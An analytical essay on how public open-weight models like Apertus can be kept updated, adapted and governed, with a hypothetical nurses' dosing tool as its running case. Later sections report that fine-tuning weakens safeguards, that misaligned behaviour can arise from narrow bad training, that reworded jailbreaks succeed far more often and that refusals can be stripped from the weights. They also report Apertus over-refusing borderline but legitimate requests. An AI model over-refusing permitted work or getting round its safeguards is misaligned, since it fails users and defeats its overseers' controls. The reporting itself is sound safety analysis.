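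It is also harder to tell people whether they are affected. A DHIS2 administrator can compare the server's version number with the list in the notice, but a derivative's name doesn't show whether the fault survived fine-tuning. In the nurses' case, fine-tuning corrected the fault for common drugs but not for rare ones. The university could publish the corrected weights together with the questions that expose the fault, so that anyone could test their own copy. This would take little work and would help even with derivatives the university doesn't know about, provided their owners saw the notice.

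In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source software projects that rely on downloaded models. Developers had changed the models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or about 14%, a third as often as they changed ordinary code libraries. They tended to add models rather than replace old ones, sometimes to check the results of a model they already had.

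The researchers chose mature and active projects, so neglected ones may change their models even less often. But a low rate of change doesn't prove carelessness, since some of these models may never have had a corrected version.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, studied Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own machine. They scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 and found 152,137 addresses with publicly reachable Ollama servers. Depending on which of five known security flaws they checked, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded in place. The overall mix of versions improved mainly because old servers disappeared and newer ones replaced them.

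These percentages probably make owners look more careless than they are. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, so many servers vanished or moved before anyone could have seen them upgrade. Xu and colleagues also counted only servers exposed to the internet, and a careful ministry would avoid exposing its own. Still, upgrading Ollama doesn't require retraining or medical tests, so people are unlikely to replace fine-tuned weights more readily.

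How far a flaw can spread depends heavily on which model has it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications (2025)* traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 98,436 of them, about 90%, descended from 161 base models, an average of more than 600 descendants each. A flaw in one of these base models could reach many users, but this concentration also means that a fairly small number of stewards could warn most of the people affected, if the stewards knew who those people were.

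Most models have far fewer derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain (2026)* examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the researchers had flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them had been fine-tuned into other models, producing 419 derivatives. However, 657 of the flagged models were used in public web applications on the site, where a flaw could affect people who had never chosen a model.

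Counts like these depend on people declaring which model they started from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse (2026)* found that when a flaw appears, makers and users of models mostly test how the model behaves and don't usually trace its ancestry. The main obstacles to tracing are undocumented base models and records scattered across different sites. A ministry's private derivative wouldn't appear in any public record.

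None of these studies followed a correction from a base model to its derivatives, so nobody knows what share of derivatives receive one. The share could fall quickly with each step away from the original. If 60% of owners at each step adopted a correction and passed it on, it would reach 60% of the models made directly from the original, but only 36% of the models made from those, such as the version of the ministry's model that the district hospital compressed to run on a phone.

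### Correcting one hosted copy for everyone

A public body that runs a model for others can avoid much of this chain. Apertus 1.5 was available through the Public AI Inference Utility on the day of its release, 24 July 2026 (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). People could chat with the new version without installing anything or, for the smaller model, logging in. Anyone running the first version on their own machines had to download and set up the new weights.

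The advantage is greatest for users who can use the shared model as it is. If the ministry wanted its own fine-tuned version, the host would have to keep a separate copy and repeat the fine-tuning after each correction. One skilled team could probably do this for ten ministries more cheaply than ten teams could, but each ministry would have to hand over its training data.

A host can also add a check on the model's answers before it has corrected the weights. Suppose the nurses' service gives ten wrong doses a day and the ministry, like PSI with DHIS2, takes 12 weeks to move to a new version. Nurses would receive about 840 wrong doses in that time. If a host added a dose check on the first day and it caught 90% of them, about 84 would still reach nurses. The ministry could add the same check to its own copy, but only if it knew about the fault and had a programmer available.

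But hosting doesn't guarantee that users will move to a corrected version. BAO Systems, which hosts DHIS2 for clients, warns in *DHIS2 release cadence* that it can't apply the Oslo team's security patches for clients who don't stay on a current version. A model host would face similar resistance from a ministry that had spent months testing one version. The host could run both the old and new versions for, say, three months, add urgent checks to both immediately, and then switch off the old one. This would give the ministry time to test the new version without letting it keep a faulty one indefinitely.

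A ministry loses some independence, and the history of DHIS2 shows that this can cause practical problems. In 2012 a ship's anchor damaged the undersea cable off Mombasa and cut off Kenya's national system, which ran on servers abroad, for about a week. Rwanda's system, on a server inside its own health ministry, worked very well that week. Sæbø and colleagues also describe a ministry that lost access to two systems for about six weeks because it hadn't budgeted for the cloud provider's bill. Other countries couldn't buy cloud services because of sanctions, and some West African users couldn't open accounts with local credit cards.

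Running a system locally also has risks. A fire badly damaged one country's server, and the ministry then discovered that its latest working backup was more than six months old. In another country, rodents gnawed the network cables. At a 2018 workshop for about ten West African countries, half hosted their systems locally and wanted to move them to the cloud, while the other half used the cloud and wanted to return to local hosting.

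Privacy is harder to weigh, because keeping records of the nurses' questions and the model's answers could both protect patients and expose them. The host could search the records for past mistakes and warn clinics that had received wrong dosing advice. But it would then hold sensitive information about patients, possibly in another country. The ministry could remove names before sending each question, but a rare disease and a village might still identify a child.

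Hosting the model within each country would keep questions sent to it under national law and off the undersea cable. The steward would have to get each fix to perhaps 30 national hosts, which is much easier than reaching every clinic and hospital with its own copy. The steward could keep a list of the hosts and require each to install urgent fixes within a set time, which it can't require of someone who has downloaded the weights.

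For most of the nurses' clinics, a national host therefore seems the best way to deliver corrections. Clinics without a reliable connection would still need a copy on a local device, and fixes would be slowest to reach those copies. The ministry could set the software around the local model to stop answering dosing questions after, say, six months without an update. The most remote clinics would reach that limit most often, so they would still need printed dosing tables.

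## Who decides on local adaptation and checks the result

A national host could install the steward's corrected weights the day they came out. But somebody has to decide what goes into the treatment guidelines and Chichewa examples the ministry has added, and check that they still work with the new version. Health ministries do something similar when they upgrade DHIS2, and the difficulty depends mostly on which part of the software they have changed.

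### What a ministry can change in DHIS2

The core of DHIS2 is deliberately general, with no fixed malaria form or list of districts, because each ministry sets up its own. The HISP Centre in Oslo decides what the core contains. It also works with the World Health Organization to publish templates for programmes such as malaria and immunisation, with forms and charts that a ministry can install and edit. Anyone can write an app that runs on top of the core and exchanges data with it through a published interface.

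| Part | Who decides | What happens at an update |
|---|---|---|
| Core program | The HISP Centre | Oslo supplies the fixes |
| Templates for health programmes | The HISP Centre and the WHO write them, and ministries choose and edit them | A new template may clash with the ministry's edits |
| Forms, indicators, districts and user rights | The ministry | They normally carry over |
| Local apps | Whoever builds them | They need testing and may stop working |

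A ministry can therefore adapt DHIS2 extensively and still take updates, as long as it doesn't change the core code. The licence allows it to change that code, but its programmers would then have to merge every later fix from Oslo into their own version. The HISP Centre plans to add more points where outside developers can attach data-entry forms, which should give ministries fewer reasons to change the core. It also wants automatic checks to detect most faults in a ministry's settings.

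The 24 HISP groups, the local support organisations in the DHIS2 network, do much of the local work. They are independent, but each has a memorandum of understanding with the Oslo centre, and most of their leaders did doctoral research there. These ties probably give Oslo a good deal of influence over the groups, though not an employer's authority.

The network had only 15 groups in 2020, and its growth has strained the arrangement. In 2023 the organisation health.enabled reviewed it for the Global Fund and Gavi, two of DHIS2's main donors. The reviewers found that skills varied from group to group, accountability was unclear, and the groups depended on short contracts. The centre has since helped launch regional hubs in Africa and Asia to coordinate the groups. It is still exploring ways to certify the quality of individual installations, so a ministry that hires a HISP group has to judge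 much of the result for itself.

A ministry that adapts a model has similar choices. It can keep its instructions, dose table and output filter when it replaces the weights, much as it keeps its settings when it upgrades DHIS2. It does have to test the combination again. Fine-tuning is closer to rewriting DHIS2's core, because it mixes the ministry's changes into the weights that the steward maintains. Some methods store the changes in a small separate file, but that file usually works properly only with the model version it was trained on.

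A ministry that wants to keep taking updates should therefore do as much of the adapting as it can outside the model's weights, though that won't be enough for a language the model handles very poorly.

### The 130 versions of VistA

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed the medical record system VistA for its own hospitals, and local facilities customised it over several decades. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported about 130 versions across more than 1,500 sites. GAO's director of IT management told a House subcommittee that no two were alike, according to Health Data Management's *VA to spend $4.89B on VistA until Cerner EHR fully replaces system*. GAO found that the VA couldn't fully define the system, even with user manuals, lists of components and its own studies of the customisation.

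Some adaptation met real needs. WorldVistA, an offshoot that extends VistA for use elsewhere, has worked on modules for children's medicine and obstetrics, which the veterans' hospitals didn't use. The Indian Health Service had its own related system, RPMS.

The VA had tried to bring the versions together. In 2011 it said it would install a common open-source version at all its facilities and contribute its modifications to an outside custodian, with an exception for security. The custodian, OSEHRA, began work that year as what the VA called the "central governing body" of the open-source community. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Open Source Electronic Health Record Alliance to Shut Down* (2020), OSEHRA grew to more than 850 members from over 160 organisations. But it could only offer hospitals a shared version, because only the VA could make them give up their local changes. The auditors'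 count eight years later suggests that the VA mostly hadn't done so.

Nobody seems to have worked out what the divergence cost. Nextgov's *Auditors want VA to better track VistA costs* (2019) reports that the VA identified about $2.3 billion in spending on VistA and related activities from 2015 to 2017, but that auditors considered only about $1 billion of it reliable. These figures cover the whole system, which would have been expensive to run even as a single version. Nextgov attributes the poor accounts partly to the many customised versions.

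If testing a fix took two days for each version of VistA, testing it on all 130 versions would take 260 working days, or about a year of one person's time. The VA eventually chose to replace VistA with a commercial system from Cerner, and expected to spend $4.89 billion on VistA before the replacement was complete.

OSEHRA closed on 14 February 2020. WorldVistA took over the VistA code, and Logica, another health technology organisation, received many of the other files. These included a copy of OSEHRA's issue tracker, which listed reported problems and requests, but Logica couldn't make it available immediately. By July 2026, an OSEHRA tool that maps how the parts of VistA fit together depended on sponsored work by a single developer, according to WorldVistA's *ViViaN* (2026).

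The VA at least owned the hospitals that modified VistA. A university that releases a model has no authority over the ministries that fine-tune it, and it can't compare their versions line by line as programmers can with VistA's code.

### Three adaptations of Apertus

The Swiss canton of Ticino wanted to translate confidential documents without sending them to an outside service. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller, 8-billion-weight Apertus model on translation data, using human translations and human feedback in the final stage. The canton's computer centre runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines.

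Artificialy also did the published testing. The small model's score on the company's benchmark rose from 90% to 94%, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The larger Apertus model scored 92% without fine-tuning. EPFL's account doesn't explain what the percentages measure or give a score for each language, so a model could have a good average and still translate Romanian or Ukrainian poorly. The canton planned a trial with about 100 employees who need translations every day. They should find errors that a benchmark misses, at least in languages they can read.

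The model was powering the canton's translation service by July 2026, according to CSCS. Moving the service to Apertus 1.5 would mean repeating the fine-tuning and tests, presumably at the canton's expense. Artificialy has already switched its tool's underlying model once, from Mistral's Mixtral to Apertus.

AI Singapore adapted the same small model for Southeast Asia with money from Singapore's National Research Foundation. It trained the model further on about 6.4 million instruction-answer pairs to improve its Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese and Malay. AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) links to the training pairs and evaluation materials, so another group could repeat the work on a later version of Apertus.

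AI Singapore tested the model on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for the region's languages. An early version covered five of the seven languages but not Burmese or Malay. SEA-HELM has a section on safety, but the model "has not been aligned for safety", according to *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026), a summary by the hosting company Featherless. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, AI Singapore's documentation for a sister model, has the same warning and tells users to do their own safety fine-tuning.

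The warning probably means that AI Singapore added no safety training of its own. It doesn't show how much of the safety training in Apertus remained after training on 6.4 million new examples. AI Singapore has also released separate safety and moderation models for the region, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Users can keep these models when they change the underlying one.

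AI Singapore would have to repeat its adaptation for each new Apertus release, and it also builds on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so it may well prioritize the versions people use most. Its *SEA-LION v4* page showed 296 monthly downloads for the Apertus version and about 2,900 for a Qwen version of similar size. A later model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, uses a newer Qwen as its base. A ministry that depended on the Apertus version might have to wait for an update or make its own.

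MeditronFO is the adaptation closest to the nurses' case. Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026), from a medical AI laboratory at EPFL, describe it in *Fully Open Meditron*. They combined eight public sets of medical questions with new material based on 46,469 clinical guidelines and on cases written by experts. Another AI model generated about 64% of the training data.

Four physicians with experience in Europe, the United States and several African settings reviewed the prompts for generating this material. Among other changes, they had the team keep treatments that might look outdated but are still standard care where resources are short. They read three sample questions and answers for each type of prompt, which was enough to find recurring faults but not individual errors such as a wrong dose.

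The larger Apertus model's average on five medical tests rose from 47.2% to 53.8%. The smaller model's average rose more, from 35.6% to 48.4%, but more than half of that gain came from one test, on which its score doubled. Even the larger model scored only about 17% on the hardest exam.

The team also checked an AI judge against 204 human raters, then had it compare answers from the original and adapted models. The judge preferred the adapted version of the larger model about 80% of the time. But it was worse than clinicians at telling answers apart by how harmless they were, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. They advise users to run their own safety evaluation before deploying a model.

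The nurses' ministry would have a particular reason to do so. For one part of the generated data, 35.8% of the source questions concerned adults, compared with 84.6% of the generated questions. That part of the training may therefore have taught the model relatively little about children.

This adaptation should be easier to repeat than many others, because the laboratory published its data and code and has already applied them to five fully open models. It could train Apertus 1.5 on the same material without asking the physicians to review the material again. But somebody would still have to test the new model's answers, and a ministry that had added its own guidelines would have to test its own version too.

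### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

In all three cases, the team that adapted the model also ran the published tests, and none of the results reliably shows whether the original safeguards survived. A 2023 experiment gives good reason to doubt that they did. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

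Later work suggests the damage is hard to predict. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that apparently trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model could noticeably alter its safety results. A ministry therefore can't rely on a neighbour's safety test, even if both started from the same weights and used similar data.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research by Jan Betley and others showing that training a model on bad material in one narrow field can make it misbehave in unrelated ones. In one experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also cite research that found medical models trained on corrupted data can still pass standard tests.

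Most of these studies measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, which the nurses are unlikely to make. The nurses depend more on its tendency to express uncertainty or tell them to call a doctor. Fine-tuning might also weaken that tendency, particularly if the ministry's examples all give confident answers. The ministry could include examples in which the right response is to ask for the child's weight or refer the question to a pharmacist.

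It would also need to test the model in Chichewa, and few ready-made safety tests exist for languages like it. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field concentrated heavily on English and gave little attention even to other widely used languages.

Apertus's developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, but *Apertus v1.5 8B* lists only two multilingual safety tests, MultiJail, which covers ten languages, and PolygloToxicityPrompts, which covers 17. Neither includes Chichewa, so good results on both would be little evidence that the nurses' model is safe.

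Governments have begun to test more widely. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards were stronger in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The reliability of AI marking varied too, so a ministry shouldn't assume that it can replace pharmacists who read Chichewa.

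### Central rules or local control

The steward could set the same rules for everyone who adapts its model, including which tests to run and what to publish. Ministries could then compare results and wouldn't each have to invent their own tests. It would also be easier to see whether the same fault had appeared in several countries.

A university in Switzerland doesn't know which medicines a clinic in Malawi stocks, or how nurses there abbreviate drug names. It also doesn't answer to the patients. If the model harms a child, the family will expect an explanation from their own government, which is a good reason for that government to decide whether its clinics use the model.

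In interviews by Stinckwich and colleagues, participants from developing countries tended to prefer UN-led coordination and international standards they could adapt, because writing rules from scratch is expensive. They wanted to begin with a few minimum requirements, such as a list of prohibited uses, and tighten them as actual risks appeared. Participants from richer countries, which have more established regulators, preferred to start with local experiments and turn the results into wider rules later.

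This was a small group, but its preferences make sense. A country that relies on foreign models and computers has little bargaining power on its own, and a common standard gives it rules to cite when it negotiates with suppliers. Some of the same participants worried about foreign norms displacing local values. They seem to have wanted shared minimum rules rather than decisions made for them abroad.

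Shared rules also need someone to enforce them. Stinckwich and colleagues cite a 2022 criticism that the Digital Public Goods Alliance had no binding guidelines on the duties of developers and users of digital public goods, and instead relied on its members to develop good norms together.

European law binds some people who modify models, but probably very few. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the changes and summarising the added training data, are limited to the modification.

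The adaptations of Apertus appear to fall far below that threshold. The first version of the small model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so further training at the same size would need about 5 trillion to reach it. AI Singapore's data has 6.4 million pairs. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per pair, one pass through it would use 6.4 billion tokens, nearly 800 times less. Apertus's own developers added 4 trillion tokens to the small model for version 1.5, and even that would probably have fallen short of the threshold if an outsider had done it.

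This test is simple to apply, but it measures effort rather than risk. A short round of fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard with far less than a third of the original computing power. The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems depend on purpose instead. If a company in the EU changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk, as some medical uses are, the company takes on a provider's duties however little computing it used.

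### Who answers to the nurse

Stinckwich and colleagues propose that every AI system recognised as a digital public good should have a published responsibility map. It would show who is responsible for the origin of the data, documentation, updates, incidents, access for auditors, complaints and remedies. They argue that it is otherwise easy to lose track of who is responsible, because developers can't control what others do with a model, and the institutions that use it may not fully understand it. For systems that could do more harm, they also want formal channels for people to contest what happened to them.

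For the nurses' model, the map could make the university responsible for faults in the original weights and for warning the users it knows about. The ministry would be responsible for its fine-tuning, for testing in Chichewa and for investigating nurses' reports. If the ministry hired a company to do the fine-tuning, the map should also cover who repeats that work when the university releases new weights, and who pays for it. Without that agreement, the ministry could be unable to use the corrected weights and have nobody to fix its adapted version.

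The map should also name an office that can stop the service. If a nurse reports a wrong dose, someone needs to withdraw the advice that day, while the university and the company work out whose fault it was. The ministry is the obvious choice, since it runs the clinics. A harmed patient also needs a way to seek a remedy, and the ministry shouldn't be the only judge of complaints about its own model.

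These proposals are not legally binding. A ministry also needs people who know how to test a model if it is to do its share, so Stinckwich and colleagues recommend national or regional evaluation centres, training for officials who buy AI, and exchanges of test questions between developing countries. They also want developers to provide evidence of testing in local languages, disclose known limitations and describe arrangements for updates, so that each institution doesn't have to start from scratch.

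They call local audit capacity a prerequisite for adopting such systems. That is hard to meet for a ministry that depends on one person to keep its servers running, so a regional centre seems more realistic than one in every country. People also speak Chichewa, often under the name Nyanja, in Zambia and Mozambique. The three countries could pay pharmacists to write a shared set of dosing questions and mark the answers, and each country could add questions to cover differences in its drug list and guidelines. Each ministry could then test its own version of the model on the questions and refuse any update that failed.

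## Whether a public model can stay good enough to be used

Volunteers and small firms have kept OpenEMR going for more than twenty years, mostly through gradual improvement. A clinic needs much the same from its record system each year, and replacing it would mean moving every patient's records and retraining staff. Switching away from a language model is much easier. If nurses find the ministry's model clumsy or often wrong, they can open a commercial chatbot on their phones, and the pharmacists' tests and the output filter don't cover the answers they get there.

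The steward would also hear about fewer faults. Many users of the first version of Apertus reported that its answers broke down in long conversations, especially those that switched languages. According to *Apertus 1.5*, the team's benchmarks had not measured this problem, and the team has since added an automatic check for repetitive text.

### Apertus's first year

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released version 1.0 of Apertus on 2 September 2025. The news site Swissinfo covered the launch in *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (Allen, 2025), a headline that invited a comparison with ChatGPT that Apertus was bound to lose. Within weeks, some users were calling Apertus "unusable" and "unable to correctly answer even the most basic questions", according to a Swissinfo article a year later, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*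 (Ibrahim, 2026).

Apertus's defenders replied that critics were judging it by the wrong standard. Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model* cites a prominent computer scientist who thought the critics had misinterpreted the project's aims. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, told Ibrahim that the team had designed Apertus as a foundation for others to adapt, not as a rival to ChatGPT. The launch announcement, *Apertus*, supports his account. It called the model a building block and said that practical use would also require servers or a user interface. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint about basic questions, because anything people build on the model can repeat its factual errors.

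In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models. Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July, nearly 11 months after the first version of Apertus. The official roadmap schedules version 2.0 for 2027, and Public AI expects it in "months, not years".

Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face by its first anniversary. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivatives. That is about 57,000 downloads for each deployment he knew of, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people rely on the model. There are probably more deployments, since nobody has to report one. Lavrovsky acknowledged that it was still unclear how far the model's potential was turning into use.

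Many of the known users are Swiss. Besides Ticino's translators, they include Bajour, a news outlet in Basel. According to CSCS, Bajour's journalists run Apertus on local machines to prepare political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

There seems to be no similar count of deployments for EuroLLM or OLMo, so it is hard to tell whether Apertus is typical. Downloads allow a rough comparison. Apertus's four million downloads in a year average about 330,000 a month, presumably across all versions and sizes. That is about twice what Tan and colleagues found for a single OLMo model in January 2026, but about a twentieth of the figure for one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus may therefore be among the more popular public models but have far fewer users than a leading company's models.

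### Strong in Swiss languages, weak in mathematics and code

The project's website, *Apertus*, describes the models as competitive with the top open models of the same size. This claim had some basis in 2025, when Swiss AI reported that the first large model averaged 67.5% on six tests of basic language understanding and common sense, compared with 67.3% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

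Version 1.5 does less well on the team's harder tests. The table shows some of the results in percent, with every model's reasoning mode turned off. Apertus, EuroLLM and OLMo are public or partly public models, while Llama comes from Meta and Gemma from Google.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
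| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5 is clearly better than version 1.0, especially at mathematics and programming. But Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, scored higher on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. Gemma 4 has less than half as many weights as Apertus and still did better on questions about Switzerland. EuroLLM and OLMo, which are also public models, trail Gemma on every test in the table.

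Apertus is also weak at tasks that require a series of actions, such as comparing flights and then booking one. The large model's score on single requests to use a tool rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, close to Llama 3.3's 71.6%, but the team did not test longer sequences. The model also can't use tools while in its reasoning mode. In one informal trial of version 1.0, iwant2study's *Apertus vs GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet* found that Apertus understood a request for an interactive mathematics page but couldn't produce the whole program. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro produced working pages with some bugs.

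Translation is Apertus's best-known strength, and the evidence is very good for Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's national languages. Bilingual reviewers, recruited from the team and its professional contacts, scored translations out of 100 without knowing which model produced each one. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the small Apertus 1.5 model scored 77. EuroLLM, with nearly three times as many weights, scored 3.5, and a small model from Mistral scored zero. Apertus had received extra training for this purpose, and hardly any company has a commercial reason to do the same.

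Results are less encouraging for Swahili, a Bantu language like the nurses' Chichewa. On an automatic measure of how closely a translation from English matches a human one, the small Apertus model's score for Tanzanian Swahili fell from 53.2 in version 1.0 to 47.5 in version 1.5. Google's older Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, scored 57.9. Apertus's score for Filipino also fell, from 60.2 to 47.5. An update that improves a model overall can therefore make it worse for a particular country. The Apertus team hasn't evaluated quality in most of the rarer languages in the model's training data.

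### How far behind the best models

Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible because even Apertus 1.5 trailed Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that was 19 months older, on most of the team's tests.

A model also falls further behind between releases. If version 1.0 started two years behind and the best models kept improving, it would have been nearly three years behind by the time version 1.5 replaced it. A health ministry can skip several versions of DHIS2, or keep an old model, without losing anything it already uses. But if it keeps an old model, its nurses may notice that other tools have improved.

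The strongest open-weight models are much closer to the leading companies' closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

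Other measures give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests may better predict how models handle unfamiliar work. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

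These figures show that a model with openly released weights need not be two years out of date. They don't show that a public institution could keep up, because the leading models come from companies. They also don't show that a ministry could use such a large model. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model.

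One company that tried Apertus 1.5 before its release compressed the 70-billion-weight version enough to run on a single graphics processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. At the same level of compression, Kimi K3 would need more than 20 such processors. For a ministry with one server, Gemma and Qwen are more realistic alternatives to Apertus than Kimi is.

The number of days by which a model trails the leader is also a poor guide to how well it does any particular job. A model three months behind on a broad index might answer questions about drug doses as well as the leader does, and both might answer them badly in Chichewa.

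### When a weaker model is good enough

Some users don't need the strongest model. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, told Ibrahim that the company uses Apertus because it is good, and that "we're not doing charity." Artificialy often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages or handling sensitive documents, though Binaghi agrees that it is behind other open-weight models on tasks with several steps. The company sells work based on Apertus, so it has some interest in praising the model, but Binaghi's praise is more credible because he also acknowledges where it lags.

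Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) makes this argument more generally, predicting that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks. It notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given job. The right dose of an old antibiotic changes slowly, so a model that answers such questions reliably this year should still do so in five years.

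Reliability is the difficulty. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for residents' questions about the city. It found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers than version 1.0, followed instructions better and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information. But the model still lagged behind commercial ones in what Liip calls faithfulness, or how fully the available sources support an answer. Liip hadn't yet used Apertus in any client project.

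This result matters more to the nurses than the Romansh scores do, because if the ministry gives the model rows from a dosing table, the model has to report them without adding anything. Relying on what the model learned in training looks worse. On short factual questions in the Apertus team's own tests, the large model gave false answers 59.6% of the time in version 1.5, up from 54.0% in version 1.0. The questions were about general facts rather than medicines, but these error rates are a good reason not to let any version answer dosing questions from training alone.

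Safety training can also make a model less useful. The small Apertus 1.5 model was tested on requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be harmless. It refused 3.6% of them early in its final training and 81.5% by the end. The team points out that some of the requests deserved a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. A nurse treating a child for poisoning might need to ask how much of a drug is fatal, and if the model refuses, she will probably use a different one.

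Privacy is a good reason for a ministry or canton to run its own model, but it doesn't favour Apertus over Gemma, since both can run on local machines. The case for Apertus is stronger where users need to know what went into the model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that this was why his organisation had adapted it. Public money also paid for training Apertus in Romansh, and speakers of small languages elsewhere might want a public steward of their own to do the same for them.

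Teo and Binaghi both think that strict rules on training data lowered Apertus's quality somewhat. The team uses only openly available data and leaves out material with restrictive licences. It also leaves out pages from websites that have opted out, even if they did so after the pages were collected. Companies can buy data or use sources they don't disclose.

Apertus's data rules probably explain only part of the gap. OLMo's developers also publish their training data, although they may use some material that Apertus's rules exclude. Their 32-billion-weight model, with reasoning turned on, scored 78.8% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while the larger Apertus model scored 21.7%. Apertus's score on the MATH test nearly doubled between versions under much the same data rules. Much of the shortfall in mathematics therefore seems to come from how the Apertus team trains the model, which it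 can improve without relaxing those rules.

Another defence of weaker models is that they are less useful to people who want to do harm. The Apertus team describes limited capability, rather than safety training, as its main protection against malicious use. Its small model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with 31.5% of those worded to get around its safeguards. The team also tests copies after removing their tendency to refuse, which anyone with the weights could do.

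Apertus is probably less dangerous than the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that one of them, GLM 5.3, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Criminals can download GLM 5.3 whatever the Swiss do, so Apertus's weakness means only that it adds little to the existing danger. Apertus also becomes more dangerous as it improves. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, points out that the abilities that would let models like Apertus defend against cyberattacks could also help criminals carry them out.

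None of this makes a weaker model safer for the nurses' patients, who are at risk from mistakes rather than misuse. The ministry can reduce that risk without committing to one model for decades, because it can keep its dosing table, output filter and test questions when it switches models. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads Liip's generative AI projects, found that such parts around the model matter a great deal. ZüriCityGPT gave the wrong population for Zurich partly because its search software had not chosen the latest source.

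The ministry could therefore test each candidate on the pharmacists' 3,000 questions whenever a promising new version appeared. If Gemma made 30 mistakes and Apertus made 90, Apertus's open training data would be a poor reason to give nurses worse answers. If they made 30 and 33, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the ministry could sensibly choose Apertus because outsiders can trace its faults.

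## Who pays for upkeep

Open training data lets outsiders trace a model's faults, but somebody still has to pay people to trace and correct them. Most of that work is on the core, the version all users share, which is usually the hardest part of an open project to fund. A donor that pays for malaria reporting in one country can count the clinics that send in reports, whereas testing the core helps dozens of countries a little, and the only visible result may be that problems don't occur.

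### The donors behind DHIS2

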